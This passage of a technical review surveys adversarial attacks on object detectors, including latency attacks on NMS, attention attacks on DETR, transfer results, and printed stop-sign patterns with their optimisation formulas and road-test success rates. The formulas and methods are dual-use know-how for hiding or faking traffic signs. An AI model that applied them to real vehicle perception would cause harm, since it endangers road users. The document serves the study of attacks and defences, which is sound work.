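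On YOLOv3, false detections made up at least 90% of the output with the attack's weakest setting and up to 99.9% with the strongest. The mAP fell from 45–59%, depending on the NMS threshold, to at most 17.8%. Neither changing the threshold nor using a softer form of NMS, which lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, helped much. Stronger settings also distorted the image much more.

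Extra boxes also take time to process. If no boxes overlap, NMS must compare every pair, or 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and about 50 million for 10,000. *Overload* (2023) points out that this time is negligible for ordinary images on a powerful graphics processor but matters on small devices. In a latency attack, the attacker tries to make the detector too slow to be useful, sometimes while leaving the real detections intact.

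Processing time usually grows much less than the number of boxes. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews an attack called Groundswell, which increased the number of boxes entering NMS in a small YOLOv5 model from 101 to about 19,000. Total processing time rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, and the detector found just 18% of the original objects. A gentler version preserved 64% of them and took 24.0 milliseconds. As *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) notes, latency attacks on detectors also reduce accuracy, so a drop in accuracy is another sign of an attack.

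EVADE, by Monteuuis and colleagues, re-tested four attacks on NMS, including Daedalus and Overload, on 15 YOLO models and measured the speed of NMS on 7 hardware platforms. The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or even between sizes of the same version. When NMS ran on a graphics processor, the models could not produce enough boxes to cause a delay of 100 milliseconds. On an ordinary processor, the delay could reach 2 seconds with YOLOv5, which passes up to 25,000 boxes to NMS, but stayed below half a second with YOLOv8, which passes at most 8,000. The hardware results are estimates from synthetic boxes, not timings of each attack on each platform.

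### Detectors without NMS

YOLOv10 and YOLO26 can avoid this problem because they don't need NMS. Jocher and colleagues describe two heads that YOLO26 uses in training. One learns from several boxes per object, and the other learns to output a single box for each. In normal use only the second head runs, so there are few duplicates to remove. The amount of computation is then the same however many objects appear to be in the image. (YOLO26 keeps the first head as an option for users who want more accuracy.)

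The attacker can still create false objects, which slow down the program that processes the detections. In a car, this is often a tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame by comparing each new detection with each object it is already following. *TrackFlood* measured this slowdown on driving videos, using one fixed perturbation per detector. The detectors' running time stayed within 1% of normal. With changes of up to 8 units per pixel value, detection and tracking together took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long with ByteTrack, a common tracker, and never missed the 33-millisecond deadline for 30 frames per second. With changes of up to 32 units, YOLOv10 and a slower tracker took 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline. The attack is digital and requires full access to the detector, so these figures don't apply to a printed sign.

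Attacks on trackers can do more damage when the perturbation is computed separately for each scene. According to the survey, SlowTrack, an attack on a pipeline with NMS, slowed the tracking stage by a factor of 454 but the whole camera system by only a factor of 28, because the other stages took about the same time as before.

### DETR and its queries

DETR and its successors avoid NMS in a different way. An encoder first updates each position of the backbone's feature map with information from other positions, using weights called attention. A decoder then uses a fixed number of queries (300 in the fast variant RT-DETR), each of which outputs one possible box with class scores. During training, a matching algorithm assigns each real object to exactly one query, and the other queries are trained to output "no object". To hide a stop sign, an attacker must suppress the query that detects it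 and keep the other queries from detecting it.

The attack in *Corrupting Attention* instead targets the encoder. For each position inside a detected object, the encoder computes a row of raw scores that determine how much attention it pays to the other positions. Suppose a row for three positions is (4, 1, 0). The attack replaces it with one of four targets:

- Dispersion makes all the scores equal: (0, 0, 0).
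- Re-ranking reverses their order: (0, 3, 4).
- Permutation shuffles them, for example to (1, 0, 4).
- Peak suppression moves the highest score to the least relevant position and lowers the rest: (0, 0, 4).

PGD then changes the image to bring the real scores close to the target, without using the detector's output in the loss. On COCO, ten steps with a limit of 8 units per pixel value cut the mAP of a DETR model with a ResNet-50 backbone from 42.1% to 0.97%. All four targets left it below 3%. The attack also cut the mAP of DINO, a more recent model in which each position attends to only a few others, from 56.8% to 1.44%. (These are averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which are stricter than most of the mAP values above.)

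The paper concludes that the weakness lies in attention itself. The evidence is suggestive, but the perturbation passes through the backbone before it reaches the encoder and may damage the backbone's features too. The strongest earlier attack, which used the detection loss, had also already cut DINO to 7.3%, so a direct attack on attention is not essential.

### Is one family more robust than the others?

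Tests with full access to the detector can't rank the three families, because attackers can reduce the mAP of all of them to almost zero. Results can also depend on when the attack stops. Pham and colleagues attacked YOLOv8, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and a detector with a transformer backbone, and reached success rates of up to 100%. But their method can keep adding distortion until it reaches a chosen success rate, so a high rate alone is a poor measure of a detector's robustness.

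*PBCAT* (2025) applied the same patch attacks to Faster R-CNN, the single-stage FCOS and the transformer-based DN-DETR. Its purpose was to compare training methods rather than detectors, and its own method made all three models more robust.

TrackFlood allows a narrower comparison of two single-stage models with a transformer, by the number of detections per frame under a limit of 8 units.

| Detector | Without attack | Under attack | Increase |
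|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26 | 6.0 | 9.1 | 1.5 times |
| YOLOv10 | 5.9 | 14.2 | 2.4 times |
| RT-DETR | 22.8 | 65.4 | 2.9 times |

RT-DETR looks the most vulnerable here, but another perturbation trained for the same detector and limit produced only 36.8 detections per frame, an increase of 1.6 times. Results therefore varied as much between two runs of the attack as between detectors. RT-DETR was also harder to flood with false detections in sparse scenes. The experiment measures only false detections, so it doesn't show which detector an attacker could most easily cause to miss a stop sign.

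Transfer attacks show clearer differences, although they don't neatly follow the detector families. Chow and colleagues computed TOG's full-loss attack on each detector and tested it on the others. The table shows the resulting mAP in per cent.

| Attack computed on | YOLOv3 | SSD, 300-pixel input | SSD, 512-pixel input | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.4 | 76.1 | 79.8 | 67.4 |
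| YOLOv3 | 0.6 | 72.7 | 73.9 | 55.6 |
| SSD, 300-pixel input | 56.9 | 0.9 | 38.8 | 50.4 |
| SSD, 512-pixel input | 56.2 | 58.0 | 0.7 | 36.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.5 | 75.8 | 78.1 | 2.6 |

Attacks computed on SSD transferred best. Attacks computed on the larger SSD model almost halved the mAP of Faster R-CNN, but attacks computed on Faster R-CNN had almost no effect on that SSD model. As with the smaller SSD model, part of the reason may be that images altered for Faster R-CNN have to be shrunk for SSD. Between the two SSD models, the attack also transferred better from the smaller input size to the larger. But resizing can't explain why attacks computed on YOLOv3 hardly affected the larger SSD model.

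Attacks did not necessarily transfer well between models of the same family either. An attack computed on this YOLOv3 model lowered the mAP of another YOLOv3 model, with a MobileNet backbone, from 71.8% to 60.1%, while the attack computed on the smaller SSD model lowered it to 42.9%.

Attacks seem to transfer more easily between transformer detectors than from them to other kinds. *Corrupting Attention* reports that *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) found that attacks transferred readily between DETR variants but much less well to convolutional detectors such as Faster R-CNN.

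A transferred attack may also cause a different error from the intended one. In one example from Chow and colleagues, a mislabelling attack computed on the smaller SSD model made the larger one detect objects that weren't there. So an attacker who doesn't know which detector a car uses can't count on making it misread a stop sign, even if the attack has some effect.

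## How can a printed stop sign fool a detector from a moving camera?

A printed sign has to fool the detector in every view that an approaching car gets of it, whereas an attacker who can edit the camera's images can compute a new change for every frame. In 2018, two groups made printed attacks that worked across views by simulating many views of the sign while they computed the pattern. Chen and colleagues printed stop signs that Faster R-CNN almost never recognised from a moving car, and Eykholt and colleagues made posters and stickers that usually hid a stop sign from YOLOv2.

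### What printing and driving do to a pattern

Distance causes the largest changes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, use the pinhole model of a camera, in which an object of width L at distance D appears

s = f · L / D

pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 0.75 m wide spans 150 pixels at 5 m and 25 pixels at 30 m. One pixel therefore covers 5 mm of the sign at 5 m and 3 cm at 30 m. Suppose the pattern consists of black and white stripes 1 cm wide. At 5 m, each stripe is two pixels wide and shows up clearly. At 30 m, three stripes fall within each pixel, and the camera records grey.

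Shrinking the image before detection mixes neighbouring colours in the same way. Only the coarse parts of a pattern reach the detector from far away. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, argue that researchers studying printed patches have paid little attention to this loss of detail.

The viewing angle changes too. If the car passes 3 m to the side of the sign, the camera sees the sign from 6 degrees off centre at 30 m and from 31 degrees at 5 m, where it looks 14% narrower than it would head-on. Motion blur also grows as the car gets closer. At 25 mph with a 1/100-second exposure, the same sign blurs across less than half a pixel at 30 m but about 13 pixels at 5 m.

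A printed pattern can still fool a detector when the image is blurred. *ARMOR* (2026), which is about defending detectors for aerial images, describes a test with palm-sized model cars in which a patch fooled an undefended detector despite motion blur.

Colour is harder to predict. A printer can reproduce a digital pattern's colours only as far as its inks allow, the print looks different under different light, and the camera then adjusts the colours again. According to *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), the red of a real stop sign differed from the red in a simulation because of reflections and the camera's white balance.

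### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, proposed a general method for making a pattern that survives such changes. An ordinary targeted attack on a classifier looks for an image x′ that maximises

log P(yₜ | x′), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where x is the original image and yₜ is the label the attacker wants. But the classifier never receives x′ itself. It receives t(x′), where t stands for everything that happens on the way, including the viewing angle, the distance, the light and the camera's noise. The attacker doesn't know t in advance but can describe a range of likely transformations as a probability distribution T. Expectation over transformation (EOT) therefore maximises the average over that distribution:

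E[ log P(yₜ | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ], with t drawn from T

The second term, weighted by λ, penalises visible changes. It compares the altered and original objects after the transformation, as a viewer would see them. Athalye and colleagues measure the distance d in a colour space where distances roughly match the differences people perceive.

The program can't compute these averages exactly, but it can estimate their gradients, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. At each step, it draws a few random transformations, computes the gradient for each and takes the mean. Computing each gradient requires the derivative of the transformation t. For a flat sign, a simple camera model is t(x) = Mx + b, which makes every camera pixel a weighted sum of pattern pixels plus a constant. If g is the gradient with respect to the camera image, the gradient with respect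 to the pattern is Mᵀg. Multiplying by Mᵀ passes the gradient at each camera pixel back to the parts of the pattern that produced that pixel.

An invented example shows why averaging favours coarse patterns. Suppose a pattern has two neighbouring cells, a and b. Up close, the camera records them separately, and the target score rises by 0.9 per unit of brightness added to a and falls by 0.2 per unit added to b. From far away, both cells fall within one pixel, which records their mean, and the score rises by 0.3 per unit added to either cell.

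An attack on the near view alone brightens cell a and darkens cell b by one unit each. It gains 1.1 up close but nothing from afar, where the two changes cancel out in the shared pixel. The average gradient over both views is positive for both cells, at 0.6 for a and 0.05 for b, so EOT brightens both and gains 0.7 up close and 0.6 from afar.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on altered versions of 1,000 photographs. They made copies of each one, randomly resizing, rotating and shifting them, changing their brightness and adding noise. On average, the classifier gave the chosen label to 96.4% of the copies. The researchers also 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern meant to make the classifier call it a rifle. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in 2. For a baseball patterned to be labelled an espresso, the attack succeeded in 59 of 100 photographs.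 Colours varied between prints, so the simulation included random colour errors. RP2, by contrast, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce.

RP2 averages over photographs and the Illinois group averages over video frames. Both follow the same principle as EOT but use a fixed set of real views, while EOT can generate new views at every step. EOT's success still depends on the chosen distribution of transformations. A wider range generally requires a larger change to the object, and Athalye and colleagues offer no guarantee for views outside that range. The test on photographs varied image size by a factor of about 1.6, whereas a sign's apparent size changes by a factor of 6 as a car approaches from 30 m to 5 m.

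How often the simulation shows each size also matters. At a constant speed v and η frames per second, the number of frames in which the sign is s pixels wide is proportional to

η · f · L / (v · s²)

because a distant sign grows slowly in the image and a nearby one quickly. During the drive from 30 m to 5 m, the example sign is under 50 pixels wide in 60% of the frames and over 100 pixels wide in only 10%. If a simulation draws every size between 25 and 150 pixels equally often, those shares become 20% and 40%. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that earlier attacks on stop signs had used such uniform sampling.

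The usual simulation also pastes a flat pattern into an image, which can be a poor substitute for a print. For *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) attached printed patches to seven objects, including three road signs, and photographed each from about 300 viewpoints. The patches were meant to fool an image classifier. Pasting the same patches into rendered views of the scenes predicted a success rate of 52%, fairly close to the 45% the prints achieved. But within a metre of the object and at angles above 45 degrees, the prediction was 60% and the prints almost never worked. Beyond 3 m, the prints worked more often than predicted.

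### How ShapeShifter computes its pattern

Chen and colleagues adapted EOT to Faster R-CNN and called the attack ShapeShifter. They had full access to the detector, which had an Inception-v2 backbone and was trained to recognize the 80 classes of COCO.

They began with the tanh change of variable from Carlini and Wagner's attack. The program adjusts an array x′, and the sign's actual pixels are tanh(x′), which always lie in this model's pixel range of −1 to 1. ShapeShifter looks for the x′ that minimises

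E[ (1/m) Σᵢ L( F(rᵢ), y′ ) ] + c · ‖tanh(x′) − x₀‖²

Here x₀ is the ordinary stop sign, y′ is the wrong class the attacker wants, and r₁ to r_m are the region proposals in an image with the altered sign pasted in. L measures how far F, the second stage's output for a proposal, is from class y′. The expectation averages over random backgrounds and random shifts, rotations and sizes of the sign. The constant c sets the penalty for departing from the ordinary sign.

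The loss averages over all the proposals because several of them cover the sign. The pruning that selects these proposals, which includes non-maximum suppression, has no useful gradient. Chen and colleagues therefore split each step of the search in two. The program first runs the region proposal network on the current image and prunes its output. It then treats the remaining boxes as fixed and computes the gradient of the loss from the detector's second stage on them. After changing the sign, it draws new views and computes new proposals.

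Treating the proposed boxes as fixed leaves out part of the true gradient, because a change to the sign also moves the boxes and changes which ones the detector keeps. Chen and colleagues report that the approximation worked well enough in practice. It also suits a targeted attack, because the search does not act to suppress the proposals that the wrong label depends on.

The penalty alone did not keep the sign readable, because a pattern strong enough to survive printing required a very small c, and people then struggled to recognise the stop sign. Chen and colleagues reasoned that people notice colour changes more on light surfaces than on dark ones, so they let the attack change only the red area, not the white lettering. This allowed larger changes while keeping the word "STOP" legible.

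Chen and colleagues made patterns for two target classes, "person" and "sports ball", which they chose because these objects are similar to stop signs in size and shape. A third pattern had no target class and only had to cause an error. They made a strong and a fainter version of each pattern and picked the strength by hand.

### The printed signs indoors and on the road

For the indoor test, the researchers photographed each print from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. They ignored boxes with a confidence below 30% and counted a targeted attack as successful if the highest-scoring remaining box was labeled as the target class.

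| Pattern | Target class reported (strong version) | Any error, including no detection (strong version) | Any error (fainter version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 13 of 15 (87%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 2 of 15 (13%) |
| "Sports ball" | 6 of 15 (40%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| No target class | – | 11 of 15 (73%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |

Chen and colleagues lowered the threshold from the software's default of 50% to make the test stricter for the attacker. The lower threshold does make hiding the sign harder, because a low-scoring "stop sign" box now counts against the attack, but it also lets low-scoring "person" boxes count in the attack's favour. Four of the 13 "person" results scored between 41% and 49%, so at the default threshold the targeted success rate would be 9 of 15, or 60%. The untargeted rate would stay at 93%.

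Eight of the 15 positions were within 10 feet of the sign, and only three were more than 20 feet away, all of them straight ahead.

All six patterns failed at 60 degrees, where the detector reported a stop sign with 70% to 99% confidence. Chen and colleagues attribute this to not having simulated the distortion caused by a sideways view. Four of the six had already failed at 45 degrees. These failures illustrate that the attack is not guaranteed to work outside the chosen distribution. The failure at 60 degrees would rarely help a car on a straight road, though, because a car that passes 3 m to the side of the sign reaches that angle only when it is less than 2 m short of the sign.

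For the road test, Chen and colleagues put each strong print next to a real stop sign in a car park. They drove towards the pair from about 200 feet away at 5 to 15 mph and ran the detector on every video frame.

| Pattern | Frames | Detected as a stop sign | Detected as the target class | Detected as something else | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 405 | 1 | 190 | 0 | 214 |
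| "Sports ball" | 445 | 0 | 161 | 0 | 284 |
| No target class | 367 | 0 | – | 6 (as a bird) | 361 |

Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame of all three videos, but detected the altered signs in only one of 1,217 frames. The untargeted pattern, which had done worst indoors, hid the sign completely in these videos. Even the targeted patterns made the detector miss the sign more often than mislabel it.

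Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so three short drives in one car park are weaker evidence than 1,217 independent photographs would be. Like the Illinois group, Chen and colleagues had no unaltered print for comparison. The fainter patterns partly make up for this, because they were also printed and the detector recognised the faint "person" sign in 13 of 15 indoor photographs. Printing alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the detector failed to recognise the strong versions.

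The patterns transferred poorly. Chen and colleagues ran the indoor photographs through other detectors trained on COCO. (Their text mentions eight, but their results table lists seven.) This time, any box labelled "stop sign" counted as a failure of the attack, even if another class scored higher. The table shows the number of photographs, out of 15, in which each detector still found a stop sign.

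| Detector | "Person" pattern | "Sports ball" pattern | No target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, Inception-v2 (attacked directly) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN, Inception-ResNet-v2 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 15 | 13 | 15 |
| Faster R-CNN, NASNet | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| SSD, MobileNet-v2 | 2 | 8 | 15 |
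| SSD, Inception-v2 | 11 | 14 | 15 |

The "person" pattern worked on three of the seven other detectors, including one single-stage model. The pattern without a target class, which was the most effective on the road, worked on almost none of them. A shared backbone doesn't explain the differences, because the SSD model with the same type of backbone as the attacked detector still detected most of the signs.

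Chen and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks like theirs generally transfer badly, but attacks using printed signs can transfer well. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that a newer attack had an average success rate of 95% when transferred to two-stage detectors.

### RP2 against YOLOv2

Several members of the RP2 team had been working on detectors since 2017. *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) announced stickers that fooled YOLO but did not describe the algorithm. A blog post that December, *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017), added that the detectors found the sign only when the camera was 3 to 4 feet away. The full paper followed in 2018, three months after ShapeShifter.

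YOLOv2, their target, divides the image into 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 1,805 in all. In the disappearance attack, Eykholt and colleagues replaced RP2's classification loss with

J_d(x) = max P(s, b, "stop sign")

where P is the probability of a stop sign in box b of cell s, and the maximum runs over all cells and boxes. If the highest probability falls below the detection threshold, all the others do too, and the detector reports no stop sign. They then minimised

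λ · TV(M·δ) + NPS(M·δ) + E[ J_d(x + T(M·δ)) ]

The mask M and the printability score NPS come from the original RP2, and T is now the transformation that places the pattern δ on the sign in each view.

Eykholt and colleagues' first patterns failed when the sign moved to a different place in the image, because different grid cells then detect it and the network combines it with different surroundings. So they placed the sign at a random position and rotation in each round of the search for a pattern.

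The other change is TV, or total variation, the same kind of smoothness term as in Thys and colleagues' patch:

TV(δ) = Σ |δᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − δᵢ,ⱼ| + |δᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − δᵢ,ⱼ|

A penalty on total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighboring pixels, replaces the penalty on the size of the change, which had produced grainy patterns that worked badly from a distance. A row of four pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3. If each pair of pixels merges into one at a distance, the row becomes 0.5, 0.5 and the pattern disappears. The row 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of only 1 and becomes 0, 1, which keeps the contrast.

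Yuan and Zhang found that total variation and the non-printability score (NPS) mostly affect how smooth and printable a patch is, while expectation over transformation (EOT) with realistic geometry makes the patch work from a wider range of views. But they compared these methods in rendered scenes, which leave out the printing errors that NPS is meant to reduce.

Eykholt and colleagues tested two attacks, a poster that covers the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers at its top and bottom. They filmed each with a moving camera, from 30 feet away until the sign left the picture, and ran YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN on the videos. The table shows the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign.

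| Detector | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (attacked directly) | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

The stickers did especially badly when part of the sign was outside the picture, perhaps because one of the two stickers was out of view. By that point the car is close and has little time to react, so these failures of the attack matter less than the total suggests.

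The transfer results overstate the attack's success. This version of Faster R-CNN reported only boxes with a confidence of at least 80%, so a stop sign detected with 75% confidence counted as missed, whereas Chen and colleagues counted every box above 30%. The results table also has no figures for an unaltered sign, so the pattern may not have caused some of the misses, particularly the 18.9%.

Wang, Luo and colleagues later rebuilt the sticker attack. With the original outdoor set-up, their success rate was 61.0%, close to the published 63.5%. They then filmed the sign from a traffic lane, as a passing car would see it, instead of moving straight towards it. Between 5 and 10 m away, YOLOv2 detected the altered sign in 90% of frames and an ordinary sign in all of them. Between 10 and 20 m, it missed many signs of both kinds and detected the altered one slightly more often. The stickers had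 a large effect only at 4 to 5 m, where detection fell to 58%. The original result therefore doesn't carry over to a sign at the side of the road.

The creation attack, an early form of appearing attack, uses a sticker that YOLOv2 should detect as a stop sign where there is none. The search first raises the confidence that some box contains an object. Once this confidence passes 0.2, the search raises the probability of "stop sign" in that box instead. The detector keeps a box if the product of the two numbers exceeds 0.1, so a probability of more than one half is then enough. (The formula printed in the paper reverses the two stages, but the explanation in the text is clear.)

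Eykholt and colleagues put several copies of the sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet. YOLOv2 detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. They call these results preliminary and suspect that the rates varied so much because they had simulated fewer transformations.

### How the two attacks compare

ShapeShifter pushes every proposal towards a wrong class, while the disappearance attack lowers only the highest "stop sign" score in the image. The disappearance attack has the easier task, because the sign doesn't have to resemble anything else. ShapeShifter's road test supports this, since the detector mostly missed the targeted signs instead of labelling them as people or balls. But the success rates don't show which method is stronger, because the detectors, thresholds and distances differed, and only ShapeShifter was filmed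 from a moving vehicle.

Both attacks are noticeable. Chen and colleagues call their patterns overt and expect people to notice them, although the signs remain readable. One "sports ball" pattern looks as if someone had painted a ball on the sign, and the detector put its "sports ball" box there, so that result is partly a correct detection. Eykholt and colleagues wanted their changes to pass for graffiti or odd lighting, and the stickers leave most of the sign untouched. But total variation penalises only roughness, so it penalises a solid black bar little more than a faint one.

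*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) objects that even the original RP2 signs were "far from subtle". An attacker could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down, and a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. This is a good objection if the attacker only wants the car to miss the sign. But drivers are less likely to report an altered sign they can still read than a missing one, which is an advantage for the attacker.

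Both works show that a physical object can fool a detector, a possibility for which Lu and colleagues saw no evidence in 2017. ShapeShifter also defeats the safeguard they proposed, a majority vote over recent frames, at least for the attacked detector in that car park. Their belief that such patterns need large changes has held up better, since the fainter ShapeShifter prints failed much more often.

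The weak transfer in both 2018 works suggests that the RP2 signs of 2017 fooled neither detector partly because they were computed for other networks. Eykholt and colleagues' first new patterns also support the criticism of close cropping, because they failed when the sign moved within the image, even though they were computed on YOLOv2 itself.

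## How did later attacks gain range, look more natural or use light?

The printed attacks of 2018 had several limitations. ShapeShifter failed at wide angles, and Eykholt's stickers had a large effect from a traffic lane only at close range. People could easily notice the patterns, and someone had to walk up to the sign to attach them. Later attacks were designed to remove these limitations, but they were often worse in other ways.

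### One pattern for near and far views

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, wanted patterns that work from 25 m away, because a car at 60 km/h needs about 20 m to brake. With full access to YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, they made stickers that hide a stop sign from the detector, and posters meant to make it report a stop sign where there is none (an appearing attack).

A poster has to keep fooling the detector as it grows larger in the image. YOLOv3 detects objects on three grids, and a false detection on any one of them is enough. Zhao and colleagues considered the finest grid, which detects the smallest objects, the easiest to fool because it relies on fewer pixels than the other two. Their nested pattern targets this grid from every distance, since the whole poster is a small object from far away and only its centre is small enough close up.

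The camera from the earlier example records their 60 cm poster as 24 pixels wide at 25 m and 120 pixels wide at 5 m. At 5 m, the middle 12 cm of the poster is 24 pixels wide, the same as the whole poster at 25 m. The poster can therefore carry one pattern that works from far away and a smaller one at its centre that works as the car gets close.

To compute it, the program simulates views of different sizes and updates the pattern X according to the size of the poster in each view:

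Xᵢ₊₁ = clip( Xᵢ + ε · sign(J) ) if the poster looks small

Xᵢ₊₁ = clip( Xᵢ + ε · M · sign(J) ) if it looks large

J is the gradient that favours a "stop sign" detection. The mask M is zero outside the centre, so near views never alter the outer part, which matters only from a distance.

The hiding stickers rely on a different technique, a loss on the detector's internal features. The program runs the detector on two versions of an image, one with an ordinary stop sign and one with the altered sign. It takes the features of a hidden layer over the sign's area and averages each channel to a single number, which gives a vector v for the ordinary sign and v′ for the altered one. The search then minimises

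α · C + β · p + c / D, where D = Σ |v − v′|²

C is the confidence of the box, p is the probability of "stop sign", and α, β and c are weights. The last term falls as the two sets of features move apart. Its slope is proportional to 1/D², so it has the most effect while the features are still similar and weakens quickly as D grows. On YOLOv3, adding this term raised the average success rate from 53% to 60% of frames, measured from straight ahead at distances of 5 to 25 m.

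Realistic backgrounds helped more. The program collected street photographs and placed the sign where a real one would stand, instead of pasting it into random scenes. This raised the success rate from 31% to 53% on YOLOv3 and from 43% to 67% on Faster R-CNN. Both detectors recognise a stop sign more readily outdoors and on a pole. Outdoors, the stickers hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 53% of frames when it stood on a pole and in 77% when it did not. These results support the 2017 argument by Lu and colleagues that a sign's surroundings help a detector resist attack. They also show that an attacker can regain some of the lost success by simulating those surroundings.

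The paper's abstract gives a success rate of up to 92.4%, but that figure comes from an indoor test. The same set-up had a 53% success rate outdoors.

Distance affected the two attacks in opposite ways. The stickers hid the sign in 89% of frames between 20 and 25 m but in only 70% between 10 and 15 m, because the real sign is clearer to the detector at closer range. The posters worked best within 10 m, where their false features are clearer. Zhao and colleagues argue that a car that first recognises a stop sign at 10 m may be too late to stop, so a hiding attack can succeed even if it fails at close range.

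For the road test, they filmed the patterns with a phone inside a car, starting 25 m away, and ran the detector on the recordings, so no car acted on the detections. The stickers hid the sign in 64% to 75% of frames at 6 km/h and in 60% to 72% at 30 km/h, so speed made little difference. The posters succeeded in 63% to 81% of frames.

Stickers computed on Faster R-CNN also hid the sign from other detectors in 58% to 78% of outdoor frames, while those computed on YOLOv3 mostly did so in less than 20%.

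### A model of the camera and four attack goals

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated camera effects as well as the usual changes in angle, size and colour. They blurred the sign to imitate a shaking camera and lowered its resolution to imitate distance. They then pasted the transformed sign into street scenes and gave the whole image to YOLOv5, which they had trained on 50 classes of road sign.

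In 80% of the simulated views, the sign was between a tenth and half as wide as the image, or 64 to 320 pixels in an image 640 pixels wide. Jia and colleagues settled on this mixture of sizes by experiment, because when the simulated sign was small, the search had trouble finding a useful direction and sometimes did not converge. The choice is questionable because most frames on a real approach show a small sign.

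YOLOv5 produces 25,200 boxes for an image of that size, and most of them are unrelated to the sign. For the hiding attack, the program keeps the boxes whose IoU with the sign exceeds 0.5 and attacks the ten with the highest confidence. For the other goals, it attacks only the one or three boxes that fit the sign best.

Each goal has its own loss. P is the objectness of a box, V_y the probability of the correct class and V_t that of the class the attacker wants:

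| Goal | Loss for one box |
|---|---|
| Hiding | 1 / (1 − P) |
| Appearing | 1 / (P · V_t) |
| Misclassification, any wrong class | 1/P + 1/(1 − V_y) |
| Misclassification, chosen class | 1/P + 1/V_t + Σ 1/(1 − V_z), summed over the other classes z |

(The last sum in the printed formula leaves out the correct class instead of the chosen one, apparently by mistake.) Another term penalises the squared distance from the ordinary sign, except in the appearing attack, which starts from a blank image.

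The fractions make the search focus on whatever is furthest from the goal. In the hiding attack, a box with an objectness of 0.9 contributes a loss of 10 with a slope of 100, while one at 0.5 contributes 2 with a slope of 4. In both misclassification attacks, the term 1/P keeps the objectness high.

Jia and colleagues printed the patterns on full-sized signs, based on a 40 km/h speed limit sign, and filmed them in more than 1,000 clips. On a sunny day, they also drove towards the signs at 20 to 30 km/h, starting 30 m away. The hiding attack worked in 96% of the frames. YOLOv5 mislabelled the sign in 90% of frames under the untargeted attack, and classified it as a 60 km/h limit in 93% under the targeted one. The appearing attack had a success rate of only 60%.

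Success rates varied widely around these averages. The appearing attack rarely worked beyond 25 m by day. At night, the targeted attack rarely worked within 10 m, and reflections from direct lighting covered part of the pattern. When the team raised the targeted sign from 1.5 to 5.5 m above the ground, its success rate between 25 and 30 m rose from 3% to 57%, but the rate within 10 m fell by 45 percentage points.

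The hiding attack also transferred better than the targeted attack when Jia and colleagues tried the patterns on four other detectors trained on the same images. The hiding attack succeeded in 71% to 98% of frames. The targeted attack succeeded in 59% of frames on Faster R-CNN and 46% on SSD, but in 2% on RetinaNet and none on CenterNet, which are single-stage detectors like SSD. The researchers attribute the gap partly to the extra difficulty of imitating another sign. The shared training data probably made transfer easier than it would be to an unknown commercial system.

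Jia and colleagues did test one such system, in an unnamed 2021 model-year car that recognises only speed limits and displays a limit after passing the sign. The car displayed the limit from an ordinary 40 sign but not from the signs made for the hiding and untargeted attacks. This was early but weak evidence that a printed pattern can affect a production car, because they give no number of runs and the display alone doesn't show whether the car missed a sign or misread it. They did not try the appearing or targeted attack on the car. Wang, Xie and colleagues later retested the attacks from both papers on commercial cars.

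### Patterns that are harder to notice

Zhao and colleagues had already shaped their stickers like a butterfly, a logo or a letter to pass for graffiti or small advertisements. Against YOLOv3, these stickers hid the stop sign in more than half of the outdoor frames. Stickers in the sign's red hue succeeded in only about 30%, probably because they resembled the sign's surface. A hiding attack needs contrast with the sign, but that contrast also makes the stickers easier for people to notice.

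Attackers can also disguise a pattern by using a generative model. They search the outputs of a network trained to produce a certain kind of image for one that fools the target, rather than adjusting every pixel freely. PS-GAN, for example, trains a generator together with a discriminator, as UEA does for digital images, and produces patches that resemble the graffiti often found on signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* describes an attack that uses a text-to-image model. Using a generator keeps the pattern plausible, but it also excludes any stronger pattern that the network would not produce.

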